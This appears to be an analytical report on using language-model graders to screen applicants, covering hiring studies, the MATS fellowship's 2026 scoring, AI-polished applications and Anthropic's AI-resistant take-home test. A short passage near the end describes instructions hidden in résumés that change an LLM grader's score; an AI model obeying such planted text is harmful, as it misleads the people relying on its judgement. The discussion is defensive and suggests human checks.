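Aka and colleagues tested micro1's system, in which a language model interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, sets a short coding task for technical jobs and rates each skill on a four-point scale. In one experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs, including machine learning engineer, completed the interview. Recruiters then chose finalists. Some recruiters saw the resulting report, while others saw only the résumé and a keyword score. Hiring managers interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiters had picked them. The managers passed 46% of the finalists chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it.

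There were only 140 finalists, so the true difference could plausibly be from 1 to 34 percentage points. A separate experiment with 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job found a 20-point difference, but it had only 70 finalists, and the unadjusted result could be due to chance.

The reports probably helped by checking what applicants claimed. In the larger experiment, the model rated about 21% of applicants who completed the interview as showing no proficiency in a required skill listed on their résumé. An independent developer who reviewed 60 transcripts agreed with 96% of the model's judgements about whether applicants had shown a skill. In the company's older records, adding the ratings to résumé data raised the AUC for predicting who passed the final interview from .62 to .79 for junior candidates and from .78 to .86 for others.

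These AUCs measure only how well the ratings predict a hiring manager's decision. Aka and colleagues have no data on how well anyone then did the job.

Avery and colleagues did follow applicants after the hiring process. They advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States, and 1,019 applicants completed a recorded interview with five fixed questions. A commercial model scored the transcripts. It was built on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and trained on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews. Four professional evaluators scored the recordings. About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn.

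Applicants with a machine score one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the human score. These figures correspond to correlations of only about .14 and .08. When the analysis included both scores, the human score added almost no predictive power, but the difference between the two scores' predictive power was not significant at the usual 5% level. The machine score's advantage was clearer for seniority, an outcome the researchers had not preregistered.

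The machine and human scores correlated only .43, much less than in the Amazon study, but the machine scores predicted these outcomes at least as well as the human scores did. A fellowship that rejected a grader for disagreeing with its staff could be rejecting the better predictor. The evaluators seem to have formed an early impression and kept it, since their scores on later questions correlated above .80 with their score on the first, compared with about .5 for the machine. The scores they gave later in the day also predicted new jobs less well.

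A new job is still a doubtful measure of performance, because people who interview well should find work more easily whether or not they are good at the job. There may also be some criterion contamination, because more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used the same interview platform. If some applicants later interviewed on it elsewhere, similar scores could have helped them get the jobs that the study counted as successes.

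Many applicants never received a score. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, 40% completed a recorded interview, while 85% of a comparison group clicked a link to say they were still interested. Among applicants whose CV scores were in the top tenth, the figures were 44% and 92%. Only a quarter of the applicants micro1 invited completed its interview. A long interview could make a fellowship's selection more accurate but still leave the fellowship worse off if strong applicants went elsewhere.

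### How far the results apply to research

Call centres save money on recruitment and training if new staff stay longer. A fixed-term fellowship gains much less from predicting who will stay for a month.

HireVue's and Amazon's models scored general qualities such as communication and cooperation, which matter in research but leave out most of what makes someone good at it. Micro1's interviews tested technical knowledge, which is closer to what a laboratory would ask a research engineer. None of these studies had a model score a research plan or a critique of an experiment and then checked how good the person's later research was.

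Amazon's participants are probably the most similar to applicants for research jobs, since they were mostly recent graduates in professional roles and some were research scientists. Liu and colleagues do not report the scientists' results separately. Because Amazon had already selected all the participants, its uncorrected .12 may be a better guide to choosing among strong finalists than to sorting a full pool of applicants.

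Correcting at least for noise in the supervisors' ratings makes more sense for a full pool. With a rating reliability of .52, Amazon's .12 becomes about .17 and HireVue's .24 becomes about .33. In the earlier example, where a grader passes the top 200 of 1,000 applicants to human reviewers, about 15 of the 50 best applicants would get through at a validity of .17 and about 22 at .33, compared with 10 in a lottery.

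The gains may depend on how much an organisation already knows about its applicants. Micro1's ratings added most for junior candidates, whose résumés predicted little. A fellowship for people new to research similarly has little evidence about its applicants, whereas a laboratory hiring experienced scientists can read their papers. Aka and colleagues regard their results as the upper end of what such interviews can achieve, and expect smaller gains for senior and specialised roles.

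The models in these studies are also old. Current models can follow a technical argument far better than BERT or Llama 3.1, so a current grader might do better with a demanding work sample. The improvement might be much smaller on material like Amazon's, because trained psychologists who listened to the full recordings predicted performance no better than BERT did from the transcripts. The answers may have contained little information about how well people would do the job.

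## A fellowship that screened 2,200 applicants with a language model

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) funds people to do about three months of AI safety research with experienced mentors. Mentors largely reviewed their own applicants in earlier cohorts. For summer 2026, its tenth cohort, a language model scored the applications first and strongly influenced which ones the mentors saw. The fellowship's records are closer to research hiring than Amazon's or HireVue's because MATS selects people to do research and its mentors later rate them.

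Most of the public evidence comes from MATS (2026), an unsigned collection of 31 analyses dated 10 May. The collection is not on the fellowship's website and reads like working notes. It mentions "project memory" and a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI system probably did some of the work. The prose sometimes contradicts the tables, which are the better guide. For example, MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* claims that applicants in the bottom three-fifths of scores "essentially never" reached the mentors, but its table shows that 16% to 31% of applicants in each of those fifths did. The fellowship's page for the cohort, MATS's *Summer 2026*, confirms plans for 120 fellows and 100 mentors and describes admissions in general terms, but does not mention scoring by a language model.

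### Three stages and a composite score

In Stage 1, applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model rejected those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It also advised each "stream" (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda) on whether to consider each applicant. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied and 1,991 passed.

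Stage 2 removed far more people. The model scored each applicant's materials against rubrics, and in the empirical track, which attracted 1,683 applicants, MATS combined the scores into a composite:

composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

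Relevance was 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the streams' research, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant might score 3 for research skills, 3 for machine learning engineering, 2 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Their technical execution score would be 2.9, and their composite would be 2.97 with direct experience but 2.37 with distant experience. For this applicant, the relevance judgement changes the composite as much as moving soft skills from 0 to 4 would.

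In Stage 3, applicants applied to particular streams, whose mentors reviewed them and ranked the ones they wanted. By the same count, 804 people reached this stage. Of these, 189 were ranked by at least one stream, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. Other pages in the collection give the number of people in Stage 3 as 1,059 and don't explain the difference. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 people accepted an offer.

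Staff chose the weights by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* tested them on 480 applicants with complete scores and found that equal weights predicted mentors' rankings just as well (an AUC of .675, against .674 for the staff's weights). Weights fitted to the data reached .710, but that figure is probably too high because the analysis appears to have fitted and tested them on the same applicants.

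### How the gate inflated the result

In the whole empirical pool, the composite predicted whether any stream would rank an applicant with an AUC of .82. However, most of the unranked applicants could not have been ranked, because the composite had already screened them out before they reached the mentors.

Even random numbers can get a high AUC this way. Suppose MATS had given each of the 1,683 applicants a random number and passed the 791 highest to the mentors, who ranked 147 of them without seeing the numbers. Each ranked applicant would have a higher number than all 892 rejected applicants and, on average, half of the 644 who got through but went unranked. The expected AUC would be

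(892 + 644/2) / (892 + 644) = .79

The real gate was less strict, since some low scorers reached the mentors by other routes. But even with the actual share of each fifth of applicants by score let through, a worthless score would still have had an AUC of about .68.

A fairer test includes only the 791 people who reached the mentors, among whom a worthless score would have an AUC of .50. The composite's AUC was .68 in this group too (95% interval .63 to .72), so it carried some information about whom mentors would choose.

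But being ranked reflects a mentor's selection decision, not the applicant's performance. Mentors chose people partly from the same kind of evidence that the model had scored. If the mentors' choices and the model's scores both favored well-known employers too much, the AUC would rise without either selecting better researchers.

The composite also predicts little about the order of mentors' preferences. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares it with the ranked lists of 25 streams. The correlations run from −.60 to +.88, with a median of +.20, but most lists had ten people or fewer, so chance could explain much of the spread. Some of the differences are probably real, since mentors in different research areas seem to want different things. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, mathematics was by far the strongest predictor of being ranked by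 streams that study the inner workings of AI models, but it predicted almost nothing for streams that test models for dangerous capabilities.

MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* proposes rejecting everyone below about the 30th or 40th percentile of those who reach the mentors, on the grounds that they have no real chance. But the table shows that mentors ranked 19% of applicants in the lowest tenth, 7% in the next, 30% in the third and 2% in the fourth. A floor at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 ranked applicants in that analysis, about a quarter.

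### Advice that caught nearly everyone

MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* shows that the model's recommendation was "advance" for 8,340 of the 9,143 pairs of applicant and stream. Random recommendations at the same rate would have caught about 91% of the pairs in which the stream later ranked the applicant, while the model's caught 97.7% (251 of 257).

| Model's advice | Pairs | Ranked by the stream | Share ranked |
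|---|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% |
| Lean reject | 801 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Strong reject | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Streams ranked applicants with a "strong advance" nearly three times as often as those with a "lean advance". The rejections included 6 ranked pairs, while random rejections would have included about 23. But mentors saw the model's advice before they decided, so it's unclear how much of this came from the model's good judgement. A mentor with hundreds of applications may have read the "strong advance" ones first.

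### People who got past the gate another way

MATS let some applicants reach the mentors even though their composite scores were too low, which gives a limited view of whom the gate was missing. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports on several groups of these applicants. Streams ranked five of the 14 who advanced because they scored in the top tenth on a coding test (36%, with an interval from 16% to 61%). Another 118 advanced because of the model's advice to streams, and streams ranked 13 of them (11%). For comparison, streams ranked 19% of all empirical-track applicants who reached them.

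Streams ranked five of the 14 applicants with high coding scores, which is encouraging for the coding test. But the analysis compares them with the 14 lowest scorers who advanced normally, none of whom were ranked, and this makes the result look better. Those 14 had an average composite of 0.06 on a scale up to 4. They had probably qualified through another track or had missing scores, so they are a poor stand-in for people who only just passed. The 14 with high coding scores averaged 2.55, slightly above the average for everyone who reached the mentors, so they were near misses rather than people the model had rated badly.

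Fourteen other applicants had failed Stage 2 but had already trained with a mentor. Streams ranked eight of them. According to the analysis, the composite correctly identified this group as below the bar, but that assumes the bar was set correctly. The mentor may have known something about these applicants that their applications didn't show, or may have favoured people they already knew. Only the applicants' later research could show which explanation is right.

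### An independent five-hour test

Anthropic and OpenAI ran a joint stream that set its own take-home test in research engineering, designed without reference to MATS's rubric. In MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, the composite had a rank correlation of +.05 (interval −.17 to +.26) with the scores of the 87 people who finished the test. The software engineering score, which should match such a test most closely, correlated +.15, and the mathematics score −.17. All three intervals include zero.

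This is weak evidence against the composite. The stream reviewed about 600 people who had already passed the gate and invited only a small share of them, so the 87 probably had similar composites. That range restriction could have hidden a useful correlation. The composite also gives half its weight to research skills, which an engineering test may hardly measure. Still, the result gives MATS no evidence that the model had identified good research engineers.

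MATS set another short exercise in which applicants assessed a fictional research scenario. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that, among 393 people, scores on this exercise predicted whether mentors ranked an applicant about as well as the composite, which came from the model's entire reading of the applicant's background (AUC .634 versus .624). The two scores had a correlation of only .03, so they seem to capture different things that mentors want. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that using both raised the AUC to .669, although the gain could plausibly have been zero.

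### Mentor ratings of earlier fellows

The summer cohort had not started when MATS did these analyses, so there were no mentor ratings to compare with the composite. The cohort finished in August 2026, and no comparison appears to be public yet. It could include at most the 108 people who accepted. With all 108, an observed correlation of .20 would be consistent with a true correlation among fellows anywhere from about .01 to .37.

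As a substitute, MATS tried one step of the 2026 process on earlier applications. In this step, a language model read each CV and sorted the applicant's skills into "familiar", "applied" and "expert". MATS ran it on the CVs of fellows from the eighth and ninth cohorts, counted the skills in each category, and tested how well the three counts predicted mentors' ratings. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares the counts with four scores that people gave in an earlier central review, for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation for AI safety.

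These percentages come from testing each set of predictors on the same fellows used to fit it, which makes any prediction look too good. Three columns of random numbers would explain about 3.5% of the variance among 86 fellows and 5% among 59. A standard adjustment for this is

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

where R² is the share of variance explained, n is the number of fellows and k is the number of predictors. The adjusted values are in brackets.

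| Cohort | Fellows | Model's CV counts | Human review scores | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eighth | 86 | 4.7% (1%) | 16.1% (12%) | 20.1% (13%) |
| Ninth | 59 | 6.4% (1%) | 18.3% (12%) | 21.2% (10%) |

After the adjustment, the model's counts explain almost none of the variance, while the human scores explain about 12%. That is equivalent to a correlation of about .35, which is respectable for a group that had already been through selection.

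The counts don't show that people grade applications better than the 2026 model did, because they leave out most of what the full rubric uses, including the scores for research skills, engineering, mathematics and soft skills, and the adjustment for relevance. A CV that lists ten "applied" skills could belong to a promising researcher or to someone who has done many short courses. The human reviewers scored broader qualities directly. If mentors saw the human scores, those scores may also have influenced the mentors' later ratings. Running the complete 2026 rubric on the old applications would be a fair test, and MATS suggests doing so. MATS already has the applications and the ratings, so this would take little time compared with waiting for new cohorts.

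MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* made a broader attempt to predict ratings from the coding test, education, the CV counts and, for the eighth and ninth cohorts, the human review scores. These features explained 7.7% of the variance in the seventh cohort, 33.9% in the eighth and 26.4% in the ninth. The text's claim that they explain less than 25% is true only of the seventh. Each analysis had only 55 to 67 fellows and apparently five to nine predictors, so as many random predictors would have explained roughly 9%, 14% and 17%. The adjusted figures are about zero, 23% and 12%. These results are too unstable to set an upper limit on what any application could predict, but they do suggest that mentors' ratings depend heavily on things an application can't show, such as the project and the relationship with the mentor.

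Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the fellowship's mission, but these ratings may not measure four separate things. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single underlying factor explained 60% to 69% of the variance in the four ratings across four cohorts. If every pair of ratings has the same correlation r, one factor explains (1 + 3r)/4 of the variance, so these figures imply correlations of about .47 to .59. MATS calls this a halo effect, and it may be one, but people who are good at research execution may also have better domain skills. Data from one mentor per fellow can't separate the two explanations.

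The analysis's claim that predicting the overall rating is essentially the same as predicting any one of the four goes too far. A second factor explained another 21% to 23% of the variance in every cohort, which is too consistent to dismiss as noise. The coding test also had a stronger negative correlation with mission alignment (−.29 in the seventh cohort and −.33 in the eighth) than with research execution (close to −.1 in both).

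MATS also measures success by reviewers' scores for the research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, these scores correlated +.23, +.11 and +.06 with mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts, and almost zero with whether fellows later published. A grader that predicted one of these outcomes well could easily fail to predict the others. The human scores for publication record did predict later publications, with AUCs of .72 to .78 in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, though these were again calculated on the same people used to fit the prediction. People who have published before tend to publish again, which helps with selection if the fellowship wants publications.

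Average ratings can't show whether selection is improving either. In MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, they stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. This suggests that the applicant pool limits quality more than the rubric does, but mentors may well expect more as fellows improve, which would keep the average flat even if selection were getting better.

### The coding-test puzzle

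The collection's most confident recommendation is to drop CodeSignal's standard coding test, or at least give it less weight. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the test predicted admission to the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts with AUCs of .71, .70 and .78. But among the fellows with mentor ratings, test scores had correlations of −.11, −.18 and +.02 with those ratings. MATS concludes that the test selects for something that doesn't help fellows do well.

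The first result is unsurprising because the test was bound to predict admission to some extent. It was one of the inputs to selection in all three cohorts, and the analysis gave a zero to anyone flagged for cheating.

The near-zero correlations are harder to interpret, for the same reason as the weak results for grades in medical admissions. People who get in despite a poor score tend to have other strengths, so among fellows, high coding scores tend to go with weaknesses elsewhere. These weaknesses can cancel out the benefit of being good at coding.

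A few simple assumptions are enough to estimate the size of this effect. Suppose a fellowship admits the top 10% of applicants by a total score that combines the coding test with all other information about them. Among applicants, coding scores are unrelated to the other information, which correlates .40 with mentors' later ratings. The test correlates .45 with the total, which gives it an AUC of about .74 for admission, close to MATS's figures. Under joint normality, the expected correlations between the test and mentors' ratings are as follows.

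| Among all applicants | Among those admitted |
|---|---|
| .20 | .04 |
| 0 | −.15 |

Among fellows, the correlation would be near zero for a modestly useful test and negative for a useless one. MATS's three correlations average about −.09 when weighted by the number of fellows, with a plausible range from −.23 to +.05. That range includes both values in the second column, so we can't tell from the data whether the test is worth keeping. Finding the same pattern in three cohorts doesn't help much, because the same selection process would distort the results in the same way each time.

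MATS may still be right to drop the coding test. It takes applicants' time, and MATS found that adding the 2026 version to the composite raised the AUC for being ranked by only .01. But the ratings of admitted fellows aren't good evidence for that decision. MATS could get better evidence by choosing a few dozen people each round without using their coding scores, then comparing those scores with their later ratings.

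Range restriction also distorts every score that MATS used to admit people, including its composite. Anyone using the summer 2026 ratings to judge how well the model sorted the 2,203 applicants will need to correct for it first.

### Later rounds and other programmes

MATS kept coding tests but changed them. In the next round, for autumn 2026, applicants to the empirical track took a test of about 90 minutes on writing evaluations of language model outputs, according to an applicant's account, *My MATS 11.0 application experience*. They also took a research-taste test of similar length. The applicant scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, apparently one of the lower scores, and eight of nine streams rejected the application. The ninth, at OpenAI, made an offer after an interview in which the applicant presented a paper. In this one case, the applicant's other strengths made up for a low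 coding score.

For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS added a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning to the first stage. Empirical applicants then take one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill before they apply to streams. The coding assessment lasts three to five hours. The process now relies more on how applicants perform under set conditions, which fits the evidence for work samples. MATS doesn't say in its public description who or what scores the written answers.

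No other AI safety programme appears to have published similarly detailed selection data. In the online discussion *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a commenter who seems to be from MATS compares MATS with SPAR, a remote, part-time programme that had accepted about 300 people in its latest round. The commenter would bet that SPAR's participants have less impact on average, but admits there could be many confounders and suggests a study that follows people from several programmes over time.

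Such a study would be more useful if it included rejected applicants. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Without the same figure for people it narrowly turned down, readers can't tell how much of that success comes from choosing the right applicants.

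## Applicants who use language models themselves

Most of the studies described so far assume that applicants write their own applications. But an applicant to the fellowship in the earlier example could paste the question about a failed project into a chatbot, add a few rough notes and submit whatever it writes.

How much an applicant's use of a chatbot matters depends on what the chatbot contributed. It may only have improved the wording, which makes weak answers look more like strong ones. It may instead have done the thinking, in which case the score measures the model's ability rather than the applicant's. Some applicants also write text to win points from a language model grader without improving the answer. These three problems need different remedies, and a fellowship that only asks whether applicants "used AI" will not be able to tell them apart.

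### What polish does to a written application

Employers used to learn something from a letter written for one particular job because writing it took effort. Economists call this a costly signal. The effort is more worthwhile for people who are likely to do the job well, so even a letter with unremarkable content can be informative.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the value of this signal on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had understood the task, and the criteria about tailoring counted double. Proposals almost identical to another by the same freelancer got no points for tailoring.

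Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a score one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting their bid by about $26, when the average bid was about $149. By the spring and summer of 2024, it helped only as much as a cut of about $15. The scores also stopped predicting whether hired freelancers would complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that had taken less time were more tailored.

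The average proposal score rose from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18. Scores also became more varied, with the standard deviation rising from 3.0 to 4.6, probably because some freelancers used AI and others didn't. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could infer much less about the freelancer from the difference.

Galdin and Silbert also estimate that without written signals, the most able fifth of freelancers would get work 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. They fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the market without the proposals. Nobody has observed changes of this size in actual hiring.

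Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website after it launched its writing tool in April 2023. Only members on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers could not see who had used it. Using it made letters about 1.3 standard deviations more tailored, with larger gains for freelancers whose earlier letters were less tailored. The correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Employers instead relied more on freelancers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the site. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, pay or job completion over the five months after the launch.

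Employers therefore seem to have adapted, at least at first, by relying more on track records. A fellowship for people new to research can't do this as easily, because many of its applicants have no track record.

Polish does not always make selection worse. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, ran experiments in hiring and start-up investing and estimated that giving applicants ChatGPT made screening 4% to 9% less accurate. But it made screening more accurate for people from non-English-speaking countries. A simple model can explain both results. Suppose an essay's score depends on its content, which correlates .30 with research performance, and on the writer's fluency in English, which is unrelated to either. The validity of the score is then

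.30 × √(share of the variance in scores that comes from content)

If fluency accounts for 30% of the variance, the validity is about .25. It would rise to .30 if a chatbot made everyone's English equally good, but fall if the chatbot also supplied content, such as a thoughtful lesson that the applicant never learned.

Applicants who write in a second language have a good reason to seek help from a language model. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two open-weight models gave essays lower marks for informal language and non-native phrasing, though these had little effect on marks for mathematics answers.

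Help from a language model may also improve the parts of an application that matter least. In two field experiments on cover letters, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not get them more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages to which recruiters gave little weight. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) found a similar pattern in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. After ChatGPT's release, essays improved a lot in grammar, style and clarity, but less in substance.

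### Whether graders favour machine-written text

Polish is a bigger problem if the grader rewards it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, collected 2,245 human-written résumés from before chatbots became common. They had language models write a new summary paragraph for each one, then asked each model to choose between its own paragraph and the original without seeing the rest of the résumé. After adjusting for measures of writing quality, they found that the larger models favoured their own paragraphs by 67 to 82 percentage points. This is the gap between two selection rates, so 82 points means a model chose its own version about 91% of the time. The three models they compared with human judges chose their own paragraphs even when the judges preferred the originals.

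The preference was weaker when the other paragraph came from a different model, and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, preferred DeepSeek-V3's paragraphs to its own. Much of the effect may therefore be a general preference for machine-written prose.

In simulated shortlists, applicants who had used the grader's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to be selected than those who had written their own summaries. However, each pool contained five people's original summaries and machine-written versions of the same five. Real applicants differ in their qualifications, so style should affect the result less.

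Telling the model to ignore who or what wrote the text reduced the preference from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. Adding two very small models that could outvote the main one reduced it to 23–30 points for all three models tested, but a panel with such weak members may be worse at recognising good applicants.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for each of 500 pairings of a real CV with a real job advert, and nine of them scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the graders saw only the letter, they scored letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 points above the average letter for the same candidate, and letters by Llama 3.1 8B 0.53 points below it. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points.

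Small differences can still change a shortlist. For each job, Pagan and colleagues took 50 candidates and gave the better half letters written by one model and the other half letters written by another. Roughly two of the 25 better candidates fell out of the top half even when everyone's letters came from the same model. In the worst combination of models, the mismatch pushed out about 1.8 more.

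The graders mainly rewarded letters that closely matched the job advert and were easy to read. These features explained almost all of the differences between the writing models, so the graders seem to have responded to style rather than to a hidden mark of a particular model. The effect of style also depends on the task. Small models may be especially sensitive to style. In Chen and Xiao's test, polishing the prose with AI changed 40% of one small model's comparisons, although the facts stayed the same.

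There is little sign that machine-written text helped applicants to MATS. The fellowship ran their free-text answers through Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). Applicants with higher Pangram scores had slightly lower composite scores from the language model grader (rank correlation −.09). On the question with the most answers, mentors later ranked 5.1% of applicants whose answers Pangram flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose answers it classified as human-written.

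These results don't rule out that the grader favours machine-written text. If weaker applicants rely more on chatbots, the grader could raise their scores for style and still score them below average. A fellowship can test this by having a chatbot polish 50 old answers without changing the facts, then comparing the grader's scores for the original and polished versions.

### When the model does the work

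Substituting a model's work for the applicant's does more damage than using a model to polish the applicant's own work, because even a perfect grader can't correct for substitution. An excellent critique of an experiment deserves a high score even if a model wrote it, but the score then provides almost no information about the applicant.

Of the 393 people who took MATS's research-judgement test, MATS flagged 24 for misusing AI tools. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 average of the 55 people in the top tier. Mentors ranked only three of the 24, compared with 26 of the top 55. MATS concludes that mentors discounted the scores when they had evidence of misuse. However, the top tier may include other people whose misuse MATS didn't catch.

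Even a modest amount of undetected substitution can make a screen useless. In the earlier example, a grader with a validity of .33 passed 200 of 1,000 applicants to human reviewers, including about 22 of the 50 best. Suppose 100 applicants, no better or worse than the rest, have a model do the task and all outscore everyone else. They take half of the 200 places, and only about 18 of the 50 best applicants get through, of whom five used a model and about 13 did the work themselves. If 200 applicants had a model do the task, they would take every place, and about ten of the 50 best would get through, the same as in a lottery.

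### Anthropic's take-home test

The best-documented attempt to keep a work sample useful comes from Anthropic's performance-engineering team, which makes the company's software run faster on specialised chips. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume explains how the team designed its take-home test and why it had to keep replacing it.

Hume spent two weeks designing the first version, after Anthropic began receiving more promising applicants than it could interview. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program for a simulated chip. They worked in their own editor, could build their own tools and had to find a bug before they could start. Anthropic normally asks candidates not to use AI on take-home tests, but Hume allowed it because the engineers would use it on the job and because longer problems were harder for the models of the time to solve completely.

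About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and Anthropic used it to help hire most of its current performance engineers. Hume calls it predictive. One early candidate who scored far above the others soon worked around a software bug that was blocking a launch, and several of the team's best engineers had come straight from university with little on their CVs. This is encouraging, but Hume gives no correlation between scores and later performance, and nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done.

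By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the time limit. For the second version, Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started the test there. This version had cleaner starting code, and its limit was two hours, partly because a four-hour test was hard to schedule. It depended more on clever ideas and less on debugging or writing a lot of code.

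The test remained useful for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour. After two hours, it matched the best score a human had achieved in that time, which came from someone who relied heavily on Claude Opus 4. Scores counted the clock cycles the finished program needed, so lower was better. Opus 4.5 scored 1,790 in an ordinary session and 1,363 after many hours in a better setup. The best human solution written without a time limit was still faster.

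Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume was reluctant, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because people still did important work alongside the models, so they should have some way to show it. Others suggested requiring candidates to do much better than Claude could alone. But people usually spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, and Hume feared that the best strategy would be to watch Claude work.

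Hume's first attempt at a replacement used a difficult problem about rearranging data on a chip, taken from real work at Anthropic. Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think. Engineers have struggled with similar problems for years, so the model had probably seen many related examples in training.

The version Anthropic adopted consists of puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language, inspired by a series of video games. Candidates must use as few instructions as possible and decide for themselves whether to build debugging tools. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried on it. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work well, and one of Hume's most capable colleagues outscored every candidate.

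Hume regrets losing the realism and variety of the original. The loss also affects the case for the test's validity, because the original was a sample of the job, whereas the puzzles are closer to a sign of general problem-solving ability. Using them requires a further inference from that ability to job performance. The match between scores and candidates' past work is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the scores predict future performance. Hume says that the team's engineers now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems and checking that those systems are correct, which are hard to test objectively in a short time.

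Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5, so its failure on the puzzles is now only weak evidence that AI can't solve them. These models can also complete longer programming tasks, so making a take-home test a few hours longer is unlikely to help.

Current models may be weaker at picking out a project's key findings or at looking beyond their first idea, so tests of those skills could stay useful for longer. But the fellowship's 45-minute critique of a flawed experiment is probably already too easy for a model. Staff should give the task to several models before using it to assess applicants. If a model alone gets eight of the nine points, a high score from someone working at home is very weak evidence of that person's own ability.

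### Text written to influence the grader

A language model grader reads both its instructions and the application as text, and may fail to tell them apart. Researchers have shown that instructions hidden in a résumé can change the score. Defences reduce this risk but don't remove it. There is little evidence on complete recruitment systems. None of the 40 works in Zhao and Wei's review tested usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together.

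An organisation should therefore not admit anyone on a high score alone. If people read every application that passes, they can catch an absurdly high score, although an honest applicant may already have lost a place by then. Staff can also check a random sample of high scores against what a human reader sees in the original document.

Applicants can influence a grader without hiding anything, by asking a chatbot to rate several drafts and submitting the one it rates highest. Suppose equally good drafts receive scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the chatbot and the grader agreed perfectly, the best of ten drafts would score about 2.3 points above the average. Their agreement won't be perfect, but models share many errors, so some of the gain should carry over. Few people would call this cheating, since applicants have always asked friends which draft was better, but it favours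 applicants who know that a model will grade them.

### What a text detector can show

A detector uses patterns of style to estimate whether a language model produced a text. It can't show who had the ideas, or whether an applicant wrote a full draft and then had a chatbot correct the English. GPTZero, the detector that Isley and colleagues used, by design applies the label "AI written" to human writing that an AI has rewritten, so a correct flag can still mislead staff about what the applicant contributed.

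Isley and colleagues could check GPTZero for false positives because three of their six admissions cycles took place before applicants could have used ChatGPT. At the high confidence level they required, it flagged almost no essays from those years. They also found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken English tests, more often than others. This is reassuring because research on older detectors had found a bias against non-native writers. A fellowship with applications from before late 2022 can run the same check on its own detector. If the detector flags none of 300 old answers, its true false-positive rate is probably below 1%.

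False positives add up when an application has several answers. If the detector wrongly flags a share f of human-written answers, and errors on different answers are independent, the chance that an honest applicant gets at least one flag across k answers is

1 − (1 − f)^k

MATS's detector checked about 2.4 fields per applicant. At a false-positive rate of 1% per field, it would wrongly flag about 2.4% of people who had written everything themselves, or about 34 out of 1,400. Errors at that rate can't explain why 37% of applicants had a flag, but rejecting everyone with a flag would be a serious injustice to the people wrongly flagged. MATS warns that false positives are a particular risk for non-native writers who use AI for editing.

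The absence of a flag proves little, because detectors that rarely flag human writing tend to miss some machine-written text. An applicant can also take all the ideas from a chatbot and write them up in their own words.

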